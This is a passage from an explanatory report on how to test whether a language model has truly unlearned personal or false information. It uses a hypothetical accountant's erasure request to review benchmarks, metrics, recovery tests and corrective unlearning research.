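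Ana's specification has the same weakness. It allows accuracy on 2,000 questions about the kept facts to fall by two percentage points, or 40 questions. If 40 of the questions are about the cellist, the model could get all of them wrong and still pass. The company should set a separate limit for each person and topic it wants to protect.

Two measures of the same retained material can also disagree. Cai and colleagues tested a method that fine-tunes a copy of the model on the forget set and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original model. When they used it to remove two TOFU authors from a three-billion-parameter model, model utility barely changed, from 0.666 to 0.656. But extraction strength, which measures how much of an answer the model can complete word for word when given the beginning, fell from 0.884 to 0.550 for the retained authors. Model utility therefore missed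 a change in the model's output about the retained authors, though the model may not have lost any facts about them, since it can retain a fact without reproducing the original wording.

### Knowledge holes

*Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) looks for damage that benchmarks miss. It defines a knowledge hole as a sensible question that the original model answers well and the unlearned model answers badly, although the forget set does not contain the answer. The forget sets were texts about drugs, weapons and biology, not personal data.

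A language model first wrote questions around keywords from the forget set, without using any unlearned model's answers. Another model then rated the answers from 1 to 10, where 1 usually meant an incomplete answer or gibberish. None of the original models' answers received a 1.

| Method | Neighbouring questions rated 1 after unlearning | MMLU accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| NPO with a retain term | 31.7% | 53.5%, 53.6% |
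| RMU | 45.7% | 58.5%, 57.4% |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers | 75.2% | 53.5%, 51.6% |

After NPO, the model scored as well on MMLU as before but failed almost a third of the neighbouring questions. A model trained with RMU could not coherently explain how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry.

The paper's figure of up to 98.7% of test cases failed comes from a different set of questions. Ko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write questions that the unlearned model would answer badly. The question-writing model earned the highest reward for a valid question that produced gibberish, and the researchers kept only questions that had earned this reward, which gave them 1,627 for RMU. Removing invalid questions and those that overlapped with the forget set left 359, and removing near-duplicates left 75. The unlearned model's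 answers to 74 of these 75 (98.7%) received a 1. Since the researchers had selected the questions because the model failed them, this figure is evidence that such failures exist and that a search can find them, but not an estimate of how often a user would encounter one. The first set of questions gives a better idea of that, at least close to the forgotten material.

Repairing the holes was difficult. When Ko and colleagues fine-tuned one unlearned model on the questions it had failed, it answered the neighbouring questions well again, but the share of harmful answers rose from zero to 10% with one training objective and 90% with another. So if the company restores its model's knowledge of the cellist after erasing Ana's address, it has to repeat the leak tests. Ko and colleagues also added failed questions to the retain set and repeated the unlearning. Over three rounds, the failure rate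 on neighbouring questions went from 38.5% to 8.1%, then 65.2%, then 27.6%. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports preliminary evidence of similar holes in models that process both images and text.

### Facts that belong to both sets

The tests so far assume that every fact belongs to either the forget set or the retain set. But in MUSE, the news articles to be forgotten often share facts with those to be retained. A model retrained on only the retained articles would still learn these facts, so an unlearned model that reproduces them has not failed.

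*From Chaos to Clarity* (Jiang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) measured this overlap with a tool called LUCID. It converts each group of texts into simple facts, such as "Harry Potter attends Hogwarts School", and discards any fact in the forget set that also appears in the retain set. A language model then writes questions about the remaining facts. LUCID discarded 31.7% of the facts in the news articles and 33.7% of those in the Harry Potter novels.

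This cleaning made the unlearning methods look better. The model produced by the subtraction method described above fully reproduced the reference answer to 14.4% of the news questions before the cleaning and 7.0% after it. Jiang and colleagues emphasise a larger effect, a 71–73% fall in the number of such answers across four methods, but the cleaning also removed 45% of the questions. The overlap is approximate because only 76% of the facts extracted from the news and 61% of those from the novels were accurate in a manual check, and the tool misses shared facts that it records in different terms.

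The cleaning suits a company that wants to remove the influence of particular documents, but it could be a serious mistake for Ana's request. Suppose the company deleted the newsletter containing her address but overlooked a blog post that also contains it, and kept the post in the retain set. LUCID would classify the address as legitimately retained and discard the question about it. Ana asked the company to erase the address from every source, so the test should find this leak.

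A single prompt can also combine the two sets. If someone asks who gave evidence against Dorian Pell and where that person lives, the model should name Ana and say that it doesn't know her address. In *BLUR*, Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this. They made Llama 3 8B forget 200 famous people, then asked about one of them and about an unrelated subject, such as a film or a car brand, in the same prompt. They measured how much of the original model's answer about the unrelated subject remained. After NPO, the overlap was 0.19 when they asked about the unrelated subject alone and 0.05 when they combined the questions. After gradient ascent, it fell from 0.25 to 0.09. Some of the fall may come from the double question itself, but the main results include no comparable score for the original model that would show how much.

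In another test, on models that had unlearned hazardous biology, they replaced a wrong option in MMLU questions with a term from the forget set, leaving the correct answer unchanged. Accuracy after RMU fell from 61.0% to 49.7%, while the other methods largely preserved it. A company that uses a method like RMU should check whether its model still works normally when Ana's name appears in an unrelated task, such as sorting a list of conference speakers.

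### When the model replaces a true fact with a false one

Suppose that after the erasure the model outputs a false address for Ana, 14 Mill Road. The company has replaced a true statement about her with a false one that now needs correcting.

Cai and colleagues give an argument for accepting such answers. The reference model would also make up answers about people it knows nothing about, so the invention may come from ordinary fine-tuning rather than unlearning. By this standard, a false answer counts as a success if it is similar to what the reference model would give. They adopt this standard themselves, although they consider it promising to train models to refuse instead.

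The argument is correct about what the company removed. If the retrained model would guess too, a guess does not show that the newsletter still influences the weights. But that does not make the guess acceptable. The GDPR's accuracy principle applies to inaccurate personal data whatever caused the error, so a retrained model that gave a false address for Ana would also need correcting. The guess can also harm whoever lives at 14 Mill Road, even though that person made no request.

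The argument also assumes that the unlearned model doesn't invent more than the reference would. A company without a reference model can estimate this by asking the unlearned model for the addresses of several hundred fictional accountants in Corvane. If it gives a specific address for 5% of them but a false one for Ana in 60% of its answers, the unlearning has probably made it more likely to invent things about her.

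Many forgetting scores reward any answer that differs from the truth, so they can't detect nonsense or invented facts. In an extreme example from *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked a model about the professions of a TOFU author's parents after gradient ascent. The model just repeated the word "always", yet it received perfect forgetting scores on probability, word overlap and the truth ratio. They therefore had another language model rate how natural each answer was, as well as how similar it was to the original. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) adds separate ratings for whether an answer is a relevant refusal and whether it contains invented information. But its instructions to the judge also give up to ten points for being completely wrong, so a confident false address would lose points for being invented and gain points for being wrong.

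### Refusing, not knowing and inventing

In *Learning to Refuse*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared several ways of making a model stop answering questions about real people. Their dataset, RETURN, contains 20 questions and answers about each of 2,492 people with Wikipedia pages. They selected the 466 people for whom Llama 3 8B answered at least 80% of the questions correctly, and tried to make it forget a tenth of those people. They trained the model on half of each person's questions and tested it on the other half.

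One method trained the model to reply "I don't know" or similar. The researchers developed another, which trained the model to give a refusal that names the person, such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about [name]." It also used extra questions made by swapping one person's name for another's, so that the model would learn to respond to the name. The table gives the results when the researchers also trained the model on correct answers about the people it should still remember.

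| Method | Fall in correct answers about forgotten people | Accuracy kept for other people | Average on five general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Gradient ascent | Gave nonsense | 70.8% | 54.9% |
| NPO | 33.3% | 80.8% | 59.7% |
| "I don't know" | 89.7% | 60.6% | 60.0% |
| Refusal with the name | 81.1% | 76.3% | 61.4% |

The general benchmarks again missed most of the damage. Training the model to say "I don't know" lowered its average benchmark score by only 2.5 percentage points, but the model lost about 40% of its accuracy on people it was supposed to remember. A different retain term, which penalised changes to the model's answer probabilities, made both kinds of refusal more reliable for the forgotten people. It also reduced retained accuracy on other people to 52.0% with "I don't know" and 67.8% with refusals that included the name.

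Both methods did much worse when the model had to forget only about five of the 466 people (1%) under the same probability penalty. The model kept 22.9% of its accuracy on other people after the "I don't know" training and 28.5% after the training with named refusals. Liu and colleagues had limited retained examples to the size of the forget set, so with five people to forget, the model trained on very few examples of people it should still discuss. A company that handles one request at a time should use far more retained examples than forgotten ones.

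The first column counts both refusals and invented answers as successful forgetting, so it can't show which method invents least. To compare the replies, the company has to consider what information each one gives a stranger who asks for Ana's address.

An invented address hides the erasure best, but it is false. A refusal that names Ana invents nothing but reveals that the company has singled her out. The model might also refuse questions about the cellist, since it learns to react to the name. "I don't know" also invents nothing, and it reveals little provided that the model says the same about other private people. Hu and colleagues note in *BLUR* that a standard reply like this would not match a retrained model's output and may leak information about what the model unlearned. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) tries to reconstruct the questions that a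 model was made to forget, and notes that unlearned models most often cite a gap in their training data as the reason they can't answer.

"I don't know" is still the best of these answers for Ana, and her specification already requires it. The company can reduce the leak by making the model give it as readily about people it has never encountered. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) includes instructions of this general kind, which tell a model to admit uncertainty and never make up details about unknown people or things. Like a filter, however, such instructions leave the weights unchanged.

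### Exposing other people's details

Erasing one person's details can make the model disclose someone else's. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion weights, on Wikipedia text. They had inserted real Enron email addresses into the text, each only once. They gave the model 25,000 prompts taken from web pages and recorded every inserted address it produced. Then they deleted the recorded addresses from the data, fine-tuned the original GPT-2 XL again and repeated the same prompts.

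The new model produced addresses that the first had not. The researchers deleted these too and repeated the process until the prompts produced no more, after four rounds. Deleting a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. The newly exposed addresses had been unusually probable under the first model, so it had probably been close to outputting them.

To check whether this was chance, Borkar and colleagues trained five more models on the full data. These revealed fewer new addresses than the models trained after a deletion. But the five models used the same data order and starting weights as the first, while a deletion also shifts the text around it. The experiment therefore can't easily show whether the effect comes from removing particular addresses or whether any small change to the training text would cause it. In either case, the models trained after a deletion exposed details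 of people whose information had not been revealed before.

This happened even with complete retraining. A model could therefore match its reference perfectly and still output a stranger's email address that the original model never did. Borkar and colleagues did not test approximate unlearning. The Enron tests in *PrivUn* found a different side effect, in which models also forgot information about people nobody had targeted.

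Adding data can expose people too. In another experiment, the researchers found 177 cases in which an address became extractable only after the model had trained on later text. When they removed later text that contained similar names, all but 10 of these cases disappeared. A retain set full of people with names like Ana's could therefore lead the model to reveal details that the original model did not.

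The company can test whether unlearning has exposed other people's personal data by giving the original and the unlearned model the same large set of ordinary prompts and searching the answers for anything that looks like an email address, phone number or street address. It can then search the training data for the details that only the unlearned model produced. Any match is a real person's detail that the erasure may have exposed, and that person won't have been part of the original request.

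## Checking whether the measurements can be trusted

Two measurements can give opposite results for the same model. The models that Gupta and colleagues attacked had high forget quality, yet still revealed much of what they were supposed to have forgotten. To check which measurements to trust, researchers test them on models they trained themselves, so they know in advance which models contain the information.

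### Models that did or did not learn the facts

Dorna and colleagues built 60 such models for OpenUnlearning by fine-tuning copies of Llama 3.2 1B on TOFU's invented authors. Thirty learned about all 200 authors, including the 20 in the forget set, and the other thirty never saw the facts about those 20. The researchers also varied the format of the training text, so a metric that responded only to format would not separate the two groups. Some of the first thirty learned the facts from reworded answers or biographies, and some of the second thirty trained on the same questions with wrong answers or on biographies of celebrities.

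A metric's faithfulness here is its AUC on these models, which is the probability that a randomly chosen model that learned the facts gets a higher score for remembering them than a randomly chosen model that didn't. Word overlap with the correct answer had an AUC of 0.79, so it ranked roughly 190 of the 900 possible pairs in the wrong order.

They also tested robustness, meaning whether a result survives changes to the model. They started with about 400 unlearned models from eight methods. For each metric, they kept the models that were still useful and that the metric rated as having forgotten. They then quantised models to 4 bits. Quantisation adds no information, so a score for remembering should not rise:

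$$Q=\min\left(\frac{m_{\text{before}}}{m_{\text{after}}},\,1\right)$$

In a separate test, they trained the models for one pass on the forget set itself. This teaches the facts to any model, so they compared the rise in the unlearned model's score with the rise in a reference model's:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{rise in the reference model}}{\text{rise in the unlearned model}},\,1\right)$$

If the metric rises by 0.2 for the reference model and by 0.5 for the unlearned model, $R$ is 0.4. The unlearned model learned the facts much faster than a model that had never seen them, so the metric had probably missed knowledge that the unlearned model still held. The table shows seven of the 12 metrics. The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness.

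| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Exact memorisation | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Word overlap | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Membership test using the loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
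| Min-K%++, another membership test | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can complete exactly when given the tokens before it, did best. A model that needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer to complete the rest scores 0.75. Exact memorisation is the share of tokens the model predicts correctly when given all the correct tokens before each one. The truth ratio separated the two groups of models best, but many models that passed it relearned the facts suspiciously fast. Most of the membership tests also separated the groups well, but quantisation often reversed their results. Dorna and colleagues cite an earlier finding that quantisation can also reverse MUSE's privacy-leakage score.

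The separate columns are more informative than the overall scores, which can mislead. A metric that gave every model the same score would be useless, but its faithfulness would be 0.5. If its perfect stability counted as 1, its overall score would be 0.67, higher than those of two of the 12 metrics.

The 60 models also make the task easier than a real one, because each had learned about either all 20 authors or none of them. A metric that separates the two groups well could still miss a single home address, as forget quality could.

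The ranking of unlearning methods can also depend on which scores are combined. Gradient ascent with a retain term ranked first of eight methods when Dorna and colleagues combined only forgetting and usefulness, but last when they added privacy.

### Why word overlap misleads

ROUGE, the usual word-overlap score, compares an answer with a reference answer. One common version counts the share of the reference's words that reappear in the same order. If the reference is "Ana Verel lives at 27 Tallow Lane in the town of Corvane", which has 12 words, each word that reappears in order adds one-twelfth to the score.

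| The model's answer | Score | What a stranger learns |
|---|---|---|
| Ana Verel lives at 14 Mill Road in the town of Corvane. | 0.75 | A false address |
| You'll find the accountant at number twenty-seven on Tallow Lane. | 0.25 | The true address |
| Always always always always. | 0 | Nothing |

If the company counted scores below 0.3 as forgetting, the disclosure and the gibberish would both pass, and only the answer without her address would fail. The gibberish is modelled on the real answer that Li and colleagues found.

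The problem is worse when reference answers are long. Dorna and colleagues point out that TOFU's reference answers are full sentences, so a model's output can match much of the wording without stating the fact, whereas MUSE's questions usually have very short answers. For Ana's address, the tester should search for the street and number in every form listed in her specification, then read a sample of the answers the search did not flag.

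### Looking for the fact inside the network

In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) look for the unlearned fact in the signals passed from layer to layer instead of in the model's answers. Activation patching, which Hochman and colleagues also used, replaces some of these signals with signals from another run to see how the output changes.

Lee and colleagues use three models: the original, the unlearned model and a reference that never saw the forget set. All three process the same question and correct answer. The researchers then copy the reference's signals at one layer, $l$, into the original model, at the positions where it predicts the answer, and measure the fall in the answer's average log-probability per token, $\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l$. A large fall means that the original's signals at that layer carry information missing from the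 reference's. The researchers ignore layers where the fall is 0.05 or less.

They repeat this with the unlearned model's signals to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l$. If the unlearned model has lost the fact, its signals should do as much damage as the reference's. If it still has the fact, the remaining layers of the original model can use those signals to produce the answer. The unlearning depth score (UDS) combines the layers:

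$$\text{UDS}=\frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l\cdot\text{clip}\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l/\Delta^{\text{ref}}_l,\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ref}}_l}$$

"Clip" sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. A score of 0 means the fact is intact, and 1 means the model has lost it as completely as the reference.

In one example, the correct answer was "historical fiction", and the researchers had trained the unlearned model to prefer "I don't know". At layer 13, the reference's signals cut the probability of the answer's tokens to about 27% of its original value on average, while the unlearned model's signals cut it only to about 74%. The score across all layers was 0.209, so most of the fact was still there. The logit lens, a simpler technique that converts one layer's signals directly into word probabilities, gave 0.801. Lee and colleagues explain that unlearning had changed the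 signals into a form that the logit lens couldn't decode but the rest of the network could.

They also tested the score on models with partial knowledge, which OpenUnlearning's set of 60 models did not include. A one-billion-weight model that had missed 10% of the forget set scored 0.153, and one that had missed half scored 0.496. Models with three and eight billion weights gave similar results.

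Lee and colleagues then compared 20 metrics on two groups of 30 models like OpenUnlearning's and on 150 models unlearned with eight methods. UDS had the highest faithfulness (0.971) and the highest overall score (0.951). The logit lens came second overall (0.902). Extraction strength came third (0.875), the best result for a metric that uses only the model's output. The truth ratio had the second-highest faithfulness but came 16th overall. A measure of the general similarity between two models' internal signals came last, because unlearning can change the signals a great deal without removing the fact.

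Part of this ranking depends on a change to the robustness formulas. OpenUnlearning's formulas penalise a metric only when its score for remembering rises too much. If quantisation makes a model write worse, word overlap falls, but the metric still gets the maximum stability score. Lee and colleagues penalise changes in both directions. The overall score for word overlap on reworded text was 0.209 with their formulas and a different set of unlearned models, compared with 0.72 in OpenUnlearning. Extraction strength did well in both comparisons, which is a good reason to include it in a test.

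UDS's designers ran this comparison themselves, using only TOFU and one small model. Using a reference model gives UDS an advantage but can't fully explain its result, because four membership tests that also used one scored 0.79 or less overall. UDS can't detect excessive forgetting because its maximum score is 1.

A company without a reference model can run only the second step. That step alone ranked the 150 models almost exactly as the full score did (a rank correlation of 0.994), but it gives no fixed value that counts as "erased". The company could therefore tell which of two attempts had removed more of Ana's address, but not whether either had removed enough.

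Scoring each kind of question separately also helps. After training one model to answer "I don't know", Lee and colleagues found an average score of 0.624 for yes-or-no questions, but less than 0.05 for names, book titles and other details. An address is much more like a name than a yes-or-no answer, so this kind of training would probably leave Ana's address almost untouched.

### Putting the details in known weights

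UDS measures what the network can still use, but it doesn't identify the weights that store it. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created models in which they knew which weights stored the information. They divided 1,200 invented people into six groups and continued pretraining two models, with one and seven billion weights, on a mixture of ordinary text and text about these people. Training on text about one group could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with a separate 5% for each group. Training on ordinary text could change all the eligible weights. Three groups supplied the forget set and three the retain set.

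A precise method would mainly change the weights assigned to the forget groups. The researchers scored each weight by how much it changed, or by how far the change reversed the earlier training. They calculated the AUC, the probability that a random weight from the forget groups scores higher than a random weight from elsewhere. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO suppressed the answers best of the three existing methods but had an AUC of only 0.515. AlphaEdit and MemFlex, which try to locate the information before changing anything, did no better. OracleGrad, which was given the correct weights and could change only those, had an AUC of 0.915.

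An AUC close to 0.5 means that SimNPO changed the weights in the forget groups about as much as any others, not that it avoided them. Since those groups had only about 15% of the eligible weights, most of the changes were in the wrong place.

Boglioni and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models on details of other people and asked about each of the 100 forgotten people 200 times. Many email addresses reappeared in models unlearned with AlphaEdit and MemFlex, fewer with SimNPO and fewest with OracleGrad. This suggests that precise changes last longer, but other details did not follow this pattern. SimNPO protected numbers, such as phone numbers, as well as OracleGrad did, and the larger model leaked no phone numbers after MemFlex. OracleGrad also used a different training objective from SimNPO, so its results may not be due to precision alone. Poor localisation is a reason to test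 a method more thoroughly, but it does not prove that the information is still in the model.

The test may also be unlike real cases in two ways. Ordinary training doesn't restrict a person's details to a small set of weights, and Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that memories in such models may not be very localised. The forget and retain sets also always covered different types of detail, because some methods did badly when both sets contained the same type. Ana's request is the harder case, because the model must forget her address but keep those of other residents and businesses on Tallow Lane.

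### Does a recovery test find the information or teach it?

If a model gives an address after further training, the address may have been in its weights all along, or the training may have supplied it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test to distinguish these explanations. They chose facts that can't be inferred from one another, made the model unlearn all of them, retrained it on four-fifths and asked about the remaining fifth. The retraining data didn't contain those answers.

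They tried this on Llama 3 8B with three methods: gradient ascent with a retain term, RMU, and training on incorrect answers. The retraining used 628 multiple-choice questions and the test used 157. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

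For facts from pretraining, such as the years of historical events, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every method that kept the model useful. For random birth years of invented people, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the rates for the other two methods were below 35%. Guessing gives 25% accuracy with four options per question, so retraining had probably recovered very little for those two.

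Deeb and Roger conclude that tests on fine-tuned facts may make unlearning look more robust than it is. They suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. This concern applies to TOFU, MUSE and all the models in OpenUnlearning's faithfulness test. But Deeb and Roger used only one fine-tuned dataset, and Chen and colleagues recovered many fine-tuned personal details after gradient ascent. Fine-tuned facts may therefore still be hard to remove, even if they are easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining.

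*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, by Zhili Feng and colleagues, criticises recovery tests in general. In one experiment, the researchers trained Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions about TOFU's fictional authors and tested it on questions about other authors. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had never seen the answers. TOFU may contain patterns that help with guessing, or the model may simply have become better at multiple-choice questions. In both cases, a tester could mistake the rise for recovered knowledge.

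Feng and colleagues similarly argue that a prompt optimised by computer to break unlearning may itself contain the answers. A 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry at most about 1,500 bits. Giving the correct options for 55% of roughly 1,300 four-choice questions takes about 1,430 bits, so the answers could in principle fit. However, earlier researchers had optimised their prompt on fewer than ten questions, and it is hard to see how it could have come to contain answers to the others. The paper's own experiment is stronger evidence. The researchers trained a small model until it had memorised a biology test, then optimised a prompt on that model. The same prompt raised the accuracy of the original model, which had not memorised the test, from 39.9% to 53.8%.

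Another objection is that results depend on the answer format. One optimised prompt raised an unlearned model's accuracy to 53.9% when accuracy was measured by comparing the probabilities of the letters A to D. When the model had to write the answer, it got only 26.3% right. Retraining also worked faster when its format matched the one used for unlearning. A model may therefore seem to have recovered a fact in one format but not in another.

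These objections apply to some tests more than others. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an earlier experiment in which RMU cut a model's accuracy on hazardous biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. Retraining on five examples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%, though five examples are too few to teach the answers to more than a thousand questions.

Deeb and Roger's birthday test gives the best answer to the teaching objection because they tried it both on a model that had never seen the birthdays and on one that certainly still held them. After the same retraining, the first model's accuracy was at most 31.2%, not far above guessing. They taught the second model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the targeted birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining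 raised it to 83%.

Their result for pretraining facts has no such comparison, since they had no version of Llama that had never encountered the historical events. Questions about other events seem unlikely to restore so much accuracy, but nobody has measured how much they could contribute. Deeb and Roger also retrained and tested the models only on multiple-choice questions, so the objection about formats still applies.

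OpenUnlearning's relearning test trains the model on the whole forget set, which teaches it the answers. The test is therefore informative only when it compares how quickly the unlearned model and a reference model learn them. Quantisation doesn't teach the model anything, but it mainly exposes unlearning that changed the weights only slightly, which is why Dorna and colleagues used models unlearned at a low learning rate for this test. Passing the quantisation test is therefore weak evidence that the information was removed.

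When the company retrains Ana's model on other people's entries from the leaked customer list, it should rank the 1,000 Corvane addresses before and after. The retraining might teach the model that many addresses there end in "Lane", which would raise all such addresses, not just Ana's. The company can also repeat the ranking for people who moved to Corvane after the model's training data ended. If their true addresses rise as often as Ana's, the rise is not evidence that the model remembered hers. The tester should also ask for the address both as a written answer and as a multiple-choice question.

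### When the forget set stands for too little

A test can measure a model's response to the forget set accurately and still give the wrong answer if the forget set is a poor sample of what the model should forget. In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 12 fantasy novels and related fan fiction, then made it unlearn one of the novels. They applied a membership test to fan fiction based on that novel. Sentences appeared less forgotten the less they resembled the novel in the model's internal signals.

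An obvious weakness of this experiment is that the fan fiction was also in the training data, so a model retrained without the novel would still find it familiar. The researchers' main experiment creates new sentences instead. They fine-tune the original model on the forget set and look for sentences that this makes more probable. They then repeatedly rephrase these sentences to make the model's internal signals for them less like those for the forget set, and keep only the fluent ones.

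Jia and colleagues compared the average scores of seven metrics on the forget set with those on 100 such sentences, using three models, three forget sets and two unlearning methods. In 77 of the 126 comparisons (61.1%), the two averages differed by more than half a standard deviation. The new sentences usually seemed less forgotten, but in nine of the 77 they seemed more forgotten. These differences were most common for the novel (38 of 42 comparisons), followed by biological weapons (22) and toxic comments (17).

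These differences count as failures only to the extent that the new sentences express what the model learned from the forget set. For the novel, a method that groups texts by their words placed 87% of the new sentences in the forget set's five largest topics, but a method based on a language model placed 63% outside all of its topics. Jia and colleagues suggest this is because they deliberately made the sentences distant from the forget set. They also had no retrained model, so they couldn't check how probable the sentences would have been if the model had never seen the novel.

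Jia and colleagues study removing broad knowledge for copyright or safety, and treat privacy requests as a separate problem of removing particular data. Ana's specification falls between the two, because it covers one narrow fact in any wording and from any source. If the company builds the forget set from the newsletter and the customer list, every example may put her name next to "27 Tallow Lane". The model could do well on all of these examples and still direct a stranger to the blue house opposite the chapel.

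Jia and colleagues also warn that someone could make unlearning look successful by reporting only the test sentences with good scores. The person who tests Ana's model should therefore write the questions from her specification, without first seeing the forget set, and finalize the list before running any of them.

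## Specifying a false claim's correction and scoring the answers

Once a model stops saying that Ana Verel was convicted of fraud, it may instead say that she was acquitted of fraud, that she was convicted of bribery, or that it has no information about her. A test that checks only for the original claim scores all three answers the same. Before choosing a scoring method, the company therefore has to decide what the model should say instead, which depends partly on where the claim came from.

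### Where false claims come from

Some false claims come from false documents, including flawed papers that journals later retract. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, mention "Bixonimania", a fabricated disease that models have treated as real. The usual definition of unlearning fits such claims best, because a developer can try to remove the influence of particular documents.

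Common misconceptions are harder to trace to particular documents. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They call a model's false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely given the training text. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 replied that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck. Larger models of that time were generally less truthful on these questions. They did better on control questions with the same syntax but no misconception, so the form of the questions probably didn't cause the drop in truthfulness.

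The model should stop stating the mirror superstition as fact but still be able to explain it to someone who asks. A developer therefore wouldn't want to delete every text that mentions the superstition, even if that were possible.

Other claims were true when they were written. If Corvane elected a new mayor after the model's training ended, the old newspaper reports are still good evidence about the past. Removing their influence would erase some of the model's knowledge of history without teaching it the new mayor's name. Correcting these claims mostly means adding a date and a newer fact.

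Finally, a model can invent a claim that no document contains. Lin and colleagues give the example of GPT-3 answering 14812 when asked for 1241 × 123, which is 152,643. Ana's conviction is also invented. She is a real accountant who gave evidence at a real fraud trial, and the model has apparently attributed the defendant's crime to her. The documents behind the mistake are all true and the company wants to keep them, so only the wrong connection needs to be removed.

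A company can't always tell whether a model invented a false claim or learned it from the training data, because the company's search of that data may have missed a document. If the model gives Ana a fraud conviction in one answer and a bribery conviction in the next, it is probably making them up. Details that stay the same are weaker evidence that the model learned the claim, since a model can also make the same mistake every time.

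### When the company finds only some of the bad documents

Even when a false claim does come from documents, the developer will rarely find all of them. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, made this a problem of its own. Let $S_m$ be all the manipulated or mistaken training examples and $S_f$ the ones the developer has identified. The fraction identified is

$$\alpha=\frac{|S_f|}{|S_m|}$$

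Corrective unlearning aims to make the model accurate wherever $S_m$ did damage, without making it less accurate elsewhere, when only $S_f$ is known. Removing true but private data usually lowers a model's accuracy somewhat, whereas removing false data should raise its accuracy on the affected topic. A correction that brings no improvement there has probably failed.

Retraining without the identified examples is not enough, because the unidentified ones stay in the training data. Goel and colleagues showed this with image classifiers. They added a small white pattern to 500 training images, 1% of the total, and gave them all the same label, so that the model would misclassify any image with the pattern. Even when they identified 80% of these images and retrained without them, the remaining hundred were enough to make the model misclassify images with the pattern.

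One existing method, selective synaptic dampening, removed this fault when only 10% of the bad images had been identified. It shrinks the weights that matter much more for the identified examples than for the rest. But it lowered accuracy on other images in one dataset by about nine percentage points, and it failed completely in another test, where the researchers had swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. They found that a few weights stood out sharply in the pattern test, while the cat-and-dog confusion was spread more evenly. A model that mistakes a witness for the defendant may have a problem more like the cat-and-dog confusion, though this is only an analogy.

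Later work has relaxed some of these limits. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% with the dampening method to 1.41%. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) does not need the original training data. It briefly fine-tunes the faulty model on a small set of similar bad examples, which strengthens the fault, and then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change in the weights. This could suit an invented claim, which has no original documents. The bad examples might be false convictions that the company's model has produced for other accountants, but nobody knows whether the correction would carry over to Ana.

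### Four possible targets

Goel and colleagues also ran tests on medical images with only two possible labels, tumour or no tumour. Methods that push a model away from the wrong label did well there, because the only other label was the right one. A language model can output many other things about Ana besides the fraud conviction, and most of them aren't true. The company therefore has to choose among at least four targets.

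| Target | Question | An answer that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop asserting the claim | Was Ana Verel convicted of fraud? | Any answer that neither states nor implies that she was, including nonsense. |
| Abstain | The same. | "I don't know whether she has any convictions." |
| Assert the truth | The same. | "No. She gave evidence for the prosecution in the Pell trial." |
| Reject a false presupposition | How long was Ana Verel's sentence for fraud? | "She wasn't sentenced. She has no fraud conviction." |

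A model can meet one of these and fail another. If it answers the question about her sentence with "I don't know how long it was", it abstains but still implies that she was sentenced. TruthfulQA also contains questions with false premises, such as one about which rules all artificial intelligences currently follow. GPT-3 answered with the Three Laws of Robotics, which come from science fiction. The benchmark would have counted "I don't know" as truthful, although that answer leaves the questioner believing that such rules exist.

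The right target depends on where the claim came from and what anyone can verify. For a misconception, the model should state the truth and correct people who assume the error. For an outdated fact, it should give the newer fact and its date. If the model has invented a crime for a private person it knows nothing about, it can usually abstain on direct questions, but it should still reject questions that presuppose the crime. The company has an official record for Ana, so her specification already requires the model to state the truth when asked directly. The specification doesn't cover loaded questions like the one about her sentence, and the company should add some.

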